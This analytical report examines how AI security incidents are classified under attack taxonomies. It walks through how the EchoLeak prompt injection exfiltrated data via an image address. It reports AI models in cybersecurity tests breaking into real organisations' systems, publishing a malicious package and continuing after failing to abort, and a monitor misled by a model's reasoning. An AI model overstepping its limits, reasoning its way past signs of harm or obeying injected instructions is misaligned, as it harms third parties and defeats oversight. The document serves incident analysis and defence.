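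The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 against applying the computer security mindset to alignment, because security engineers face clever opponents who search for any flaw, while alignment has no such opponent unless training has already failed. If so, a developer who thinks mainly about containing an enemy may neglect the better option of not creating one. Control researchers can accept most of this. Their methods are for cases where training has failed and nobody has noticed, and Pope's argument doesn't show that such cases are rare.

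Another objection is that calling the model an adversary could make a company's own bad instruction look like somebody else's fault. In its article on agents, Trend Micro wrote that such systems are not responsible for going rogue and that "we can't blame the math". It recommended naming a person who answers for each one. If the owner of the office assistant set a target that rewarded deletion, the incident report should probably start with that target.

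The analogy also fits only some cases. It suits deceptive behaviour and the more dramatic forms of loss of control, where a model works against its overseers, but it suits mistakes badly. The agent that overloads a power line isn't concealing anything, so a monitor that looks for signs of concealment will miss the mistake. Reward hacking falls in between, since o1 made no reported attempt to conceal how it got the flag. A monitor that checked o1's method as well as its answer would have caught the hack, but the reason to check would have been an unclear task rather than suspicion of the model.

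So the adversary model is worth adopting for containment, but not as a general theory of what goes wrong. Testers could start with tools that MITRE is already building. Cunningham reports that the Secure AI project has written playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, and that testers can choose which model to run them on. They could then run the same playbook again, replacing the injected text with an ordinary instruction, such as a request to reduce the number of open complaints. If the assistant deleted messages both times, filtering strangers' emails would not be enough to prevent this.

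## Classifying real incidents

Classifying a real incident means reducing an account of it, often one that omits the cause, to a few identifiers from an attack catalogue. Other people then count those identifiers, and some use the counts to decide what to fix or whether to pay a claim. The table lists the five steps of classification and a common error at each.

| Step | What the analyst does | Common error | How the error shows |
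|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the boundary | Decides whether the report concerns the model, the product around it or the whole company | Draws the boundary around the part that the analyst's own team runs | Two teams file one event as two unrelated incidents |
| List the events | Writes down what happened, in order, without naming causes | Starts from the visible harm | The list contains a loss but no way in |
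| Ask who intended what | Notes what each person or system was trying to do, with the evidence | Accepts a stated reason as the real one | The label later changes although the events have not |
| Match events to entries | Finds an entry whose definition fits each event | Matches on a shared word, or gives the whole incident one label | The entry's remedy would not have prevented the event |
| Record what fits nowhere | Keeps a list of unmatched events | Forces every event into the nearest entry | One entry holds cases that have nothing in common |

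Analysts who look for a culprit before listing all the events can settle on the wrong cause. Suppose a company finds that its AI office assistant has sent the customer list to a stranger, and an analyst blames a suspicious email from that morning. A full list of events might have shown that the assistant sent smaller files to the same address a week earlier, before the email arrived.

### EchoLeak

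EchoLeak is one of the easiest AI incidents to classify. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a company's confidential data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, a "zero-click" vulnerability, meaning the victim did not have to open or press anything.

An attacker only had to send an email containing instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents. It followed the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's program fetched the image automatically, and the request sent the text to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said the flaw had harmed no customers.

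An analyst has to draw the boundary here around the whole product. If it covered only the language model, the list of events would include the model following instructions but not the image, without which nothing would have left the company.

| Event | ATLAS technique | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider emails instructions meant for Copilot | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
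| Copilot retrieves the email and obeys it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Copilot puts confidential text into an image's address | LLM Data Leakage | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse and Exploitation, at a stretch |
| The employee's program fetches the image | LLM Response Rendering | Improper Output Handling | No close match |

One attack therefore needs three entries from the LLM list. If a database allows only one label per incident, classifiers have to choose between the method of attack (Prompt Injection) and the harm (Sensitive Information Disclosure). OWASP's classifiers may have made this choice for the 7,714 incidents behind the 2026 ranking.

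The safety taxonomies add little, because they classify EchoLeak the same way as the invoice with hidden white text. Google DeepMind's taxonomy puts both closest to misuse, and the MIT repository classes both as attacks on an AI system.

The intent behind EchoLeak is harder to classify than it looks, because researchers wrote the email. MITRE would call it an exercise. It should be included in a count of flaws in real products but not in a count of criminal attacks.

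The leak was possible because Copilot combined three features that customers want: it could read confidential files, it also read strangers' mail, and its answers could load material from outside. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Leung and colleagues list it as a separate threat. The entries in the table don't capture it well because each covers only one part.

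### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing, so without the search no incident database would have included those two intrusions.

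In August, Anthropic also found a case among transcripts that the July search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes all four cases.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where to search. Anthropic has studied three of the cases in depth.

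| Model | What it did | How it read the signs that the target was real | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise | Continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Saw that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Continued |
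| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake | Stopped |

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The classification depends on where the boundary is drawn. If it is drawn around one victim's network, the incident was an ordinary intrusion through weak passwords and exposed services, and MITRE's ATT&CK has techniques for it. ATLAS fits badly because the victims' AI systems were not the target. Its closest technique in subject is Deploy AI Agent, but that technique involves an intruder who deploys the agent on purpose. If the boundary is drawn around the test environment, the incident was a containment failure in which the threat was already inside.

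Three descriptions each explain a different part of what happened.

| Description | What it explains | Nearest entry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Why the models could reach real systems | No close match in ATLAS or OWASP's two AI lists | Isolate the test network and check the isolation |
| Excessive agency | Why nothing restrained them once they got there | Excessive Agency | Block systems outside the exercise and have a person approve risky steps |
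| Misalignment | Why they attacked despite signs that the targets were real | Rogue Agents, on some readings | Change the training |

Misconfiguration and excessive agency overlap. The open connection was a permission the task did not need, so it counts as excessive agency even though nobody meant to grant it. The models' ability to break into computers was not excessive, since the test measured it. Their autonomy is easier to criticise, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

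Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That makes the misconfiguration a necessary cause, but it doesn't show that the models' behaviour was acceptable. Finding out what the models contributed requires comparing different models in the same environment.

Anthropic did this in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The difference must come from the models. The percentages are a poor guide to real-world behaviour, though, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

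A separate incident supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't be the explanation.

The right label also differs between the models. Anthropic reran parts of the original transcripts after editing the evidence in them. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. A clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have helped, so a failure to set limits explains much of the Opus 4.7 case. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the evidence of a real target became stronger, and stopped only when the evidence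 was unambiguous, so misalignment explains more of its case. The internal model originally stopped but carried on in most reruns, which suggests its good behaviour was partly luck.

### What the model knew

Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from a mistake by what the AI knew. The fresh-session check would help to tell the two apart, and Anthropic's investigation included something close to it. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the run, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

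So the model could read the evidence correctly but did not do so during the run. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It doesn't fit neatly into either of DeepMind's categories, because a model that has reasoned its way to a convenient belief doesn't exactly know the belief is false, but hasn't made an innocent mistake either. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state. Misalignment seems the better label for Mythos 5, but an analyst should record it as doubtful. Opus 4.7's case is closer to a mistake about permission, made worse by its failure to check.

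Under the MIT repository's codes, the cause was an AI system and the timing was before deployment, because these were pre-release tests. An analyst who filtered the records for harm from deployed systems would therefore miss a package that had run on 15 live machines.

Anthropic changed its classification of the incidents. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A day later, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary published by the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar drew the same lesson from them as from OpenAI's escape, which he had called more a story about containment than about an attacker. In September Anthropic attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, though the facts of the three original cases were largely the same. It explained that in July it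 had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

One of its automated monitors was prone to the same error. When it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An analyst can avoid this error by recording what a model did before reading its reasoning.

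The September label deserves more trust than the July one because it is based on experiments and is less flattering to Anthropic, which sells these models. But Anthropic was still investigating itself. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to examine all four incidents.

One probable contributor fits no category. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks dropping those tasks was a mistake that probably made the model worse aligned. The attack catalogues have entries for training that somebody has tampered with, but this was an ordinary product decision.

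### An attacker filed under Excessive Agency

OWASP regularly publishes round-ups of incidents with its own labels. One round-up (OWASP, 2026) covers January 1 to April 11, 2026, and is not meant to be exhaustive, according to its introduction. The news site Claw Times reports that OWASP matches eight incidents in this round-up to both of its AI lists.

One of the eight is a breach of Mexican government agencies. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit development, and that the breach exposed about 150 gigabytes of data. According to Claw Times, OWASP classified it under Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation.

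If Claw Times is right, the first of those labels, "excessive agency", is hard to defend. OWASP's remedy is for a product's owner to restrict the model, but here the attackers were running Claude, and they wanted it to do as much as possible. Changing the Mexican agencies' own AI permissions would not have prevented the break-in. One could argue that Claude, as a public product, can do more than most of its customers need, but by that standard any powerful tool in a criminal's hands would have excessive agency. Google DeepMind's category of "misuse" fits the case easily.

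The likely reason for the choice is that neither OWASP list has an entry for attackers using AI as a tool. The round-up also includes an agent on the OpenClaw platform that deleted the contents of a user's inbox, which is the kind of event Excessive Agency was written to cover. Counting both cases under that entry combines an incident in which the user was the attacker with one in which the user was the victim, so the total is a poor measure of how many products need tighter permissions.

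OWASP's renumbering of its entries also makes it harder to count incidents across its round-ups. The round-up for early 2026 uses the 2025 list, in which LLM06 is excessive agency, while the one for July to September uses the 2026 list, in which LLM06 is runaway costs. A count of "LLM06" across the year would therefore combine two different risks.

The same caution applies to larger collections. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, matches every entry to both OWASP lists, ATLAS and a NIST framework. Its chart for language models uses the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list. Since OWASP's lists and ATLAS leave out some kinds of failure, some of these matches are probably forced.

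### Coding many cases at once

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, using a taxonomy of nine domains. The cases date from May 30 to November 17, 2025, and three domains account for 93% of them.

| Domain | Cases | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
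| Misuse | 81 | 61% | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, deepfakes, disinformation, staff using unapproved AI |
| Unreliable Outputs | 36 | 27% | Invented facts and sources, faulty logic, with no outside manipulation |
| Supply Chain | 7 | 5% | Compromised models, software and data feeds |
| The other six domains | 9 | 7% | Poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, drift, theft of intellectual property |

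Huwyler concludes that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice, while academics prefer to study novel attacks. The figure for unreliable outputs is useful because it shows that more than a quarter of the cases involved no attacker and would have no technique in ATLAS. The figure for misuse is harder to interpret because it combines cases with different victims and remedies, such as a stranger hijacking a company's assistant and a fraudster making a fake video. Public incident databases also draw heavily on press reports, which are more likely to cover events that outsiders can see. Huwyler makes a similar point about the low counts for bias and drift.

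The paper is also inconsistent. Its methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but its results section gives a shorter period and lists misuse as the most common. The results are more specific, so they are more likely to be correct.

All 133 cases fitted the taxonomy, which Huwyler presents as validation. This is weak support, since a domain as broad as Misuse can cover almost any case. EchoLeak would fit three domains, as a prompt injection (Misuse), a leak of sensitive data (Privacy) and an exfiltration (IP Threat). A better test would be whether two people, working separately, assign the same case to the same domain. Huwyler doesn't report such a test or say how many people classified the cases.

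Raw agreement would not be enough either. Suppose two people sorted the cases at random, each using Huwyler's proportions. They would still agree about 45% of the time, because 0.61² + 0.27² is already about 0.44. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders had agreed on 80% of cases, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.64. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

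*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, did measure agreement, but it classified attacks from 932 research papers rather than incidents. The team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, merged the duplicates into 2,521 groups, and sorted these into a taxonomy with 507 narrow types. They arranged the types in a grid with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the defence the attack gets around.

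Two people classified the same 115 samples and chose the same cell of the grid 86.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70 for the narrow types. That agreement is respectable, but they still put about one sample in seven in different cells, even though they had the same definitions. Incident reports are usually vaguer than research papers, so agreement on them would probably be lower.

One well-known attack, GCG, which searches for strings of characters that get past a model's safety training, appeared under 29 names. Exact name matching placed only 2.1% of the attack groups and approximate matching another 2.7%, so a language model had to place the rest by meaning.

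Iyer and colleagues used the grid to check what standard tests cover. The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench tests attempts to get harmful output, while the other two test hidden instructions to agents, with no overlap between the two kinds of test. Even with three more benchmarks added, none of the six tests attacks that disrupt a service.

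The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, however, so it partly depends on how the researchers divided the grid. The six cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, or 81%, because research is so concentrated on jailbreaks. The benchmarks don't test all 409, since HarmBench uses only 18 methods and its cells contain 364 types.

EchoLeak shows a weakness in those lines. It used a hidden instruction to steal information, so it would be expected in the cell for indirect injection and information exfiltration, but the taxonomy has no attack types there. Of its 49 types of indirect injection, 45 are under hijacking a system and its tools, and four are under disruption. Yet the audit lists InjecAgent and AgentDojo as covering the empty cell. The team's rule assigns an attack to hijacking if it needs the model to act, so EchoLeak goes there, but that category doesn't show that its purpose was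 theft. The grid also has no place for the assistant that deletes complaints, because every row begins with an attacker's target.

### When a label decides who pays

Leung and colleagues applied such labels outside security, to insurance. They compared 55 threats, mostly from OWASP's lists and ATLAS, with 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements for AI, six older types of policy and six kinds of exclusion. They gave each cell in the resulting grid of 1,430 one of four codes. Each of the ten entries in OWASP's agentic list has its own row.

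| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public materials name the threat or clearly capture it | A policy advertised as covering hallucination |
| Silent | The policy neither includes nor excludes the threat | A cyber policy that covers "unauthorized access", applied to a prompt injection |
| Excluded | The wording rules the threat out | An endorsement that removes claims arising from generative AI |
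| No position | The product doesn't address the threat | A deepfake endorsement, applied to a model that slowly loses accuracy |

Whether insurance covers a leak like EchoLeak can depend on how the leak is described. A cyber policy may pay if the insurer accepts that a stranger's email amounted to unauthorised access, but the claim becomes doubtful if the insurer says that nobody entered the system because the company's own assistant read the email and sent the data. A liability policy with the exclusion for generative AI may not cover the leak at all. In the case of the assistant that deletes complaints, there is no intruder, so the owner would probably do better with a policy that covers errors by AI agents.

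The grid describes what insurers claim in public, and Leung and colleagues say it doesn't predict payments. They coded a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might be narrower, so they treat the number of covered cells as an upper limit. Three people coded each cell independently and settled disagreements by discussion, leaning towards the more cautious code. Leung and colleagues don't report how often the coders disagreed. Some of the 55 threats also overlap, such as direct and indirect prompt injection, which have separate rows although they almost always go together for insurance purposes.

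How an incident is labelled can also affect what a company must report to regulators. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, which it defines as flaws that a malicious actor has used. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new duty as not aimed at excessive agency. A company that classifies an agent's destructive behaviour as a malfunction may therefore have less to report than one that finds an intruder, although the Act also covers some severe security incidents.

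Leung and colleagues worry most that, because many companies build on the same few models, one fault in a model could cause losses at all of them at once. Filing incidents by product would hide this threat. Insurers can absorb a very large loss at one customer, but they depend on most customers not having the same loss at the same time. If 500 companies each reported that an assistant had deleted some records, an analyst might file 500 cases of excessive agency and attribute each to that company's badly set permissions. The analyst could tell whether the cases were one failure only if the reports recorded which model and version each assistant used.
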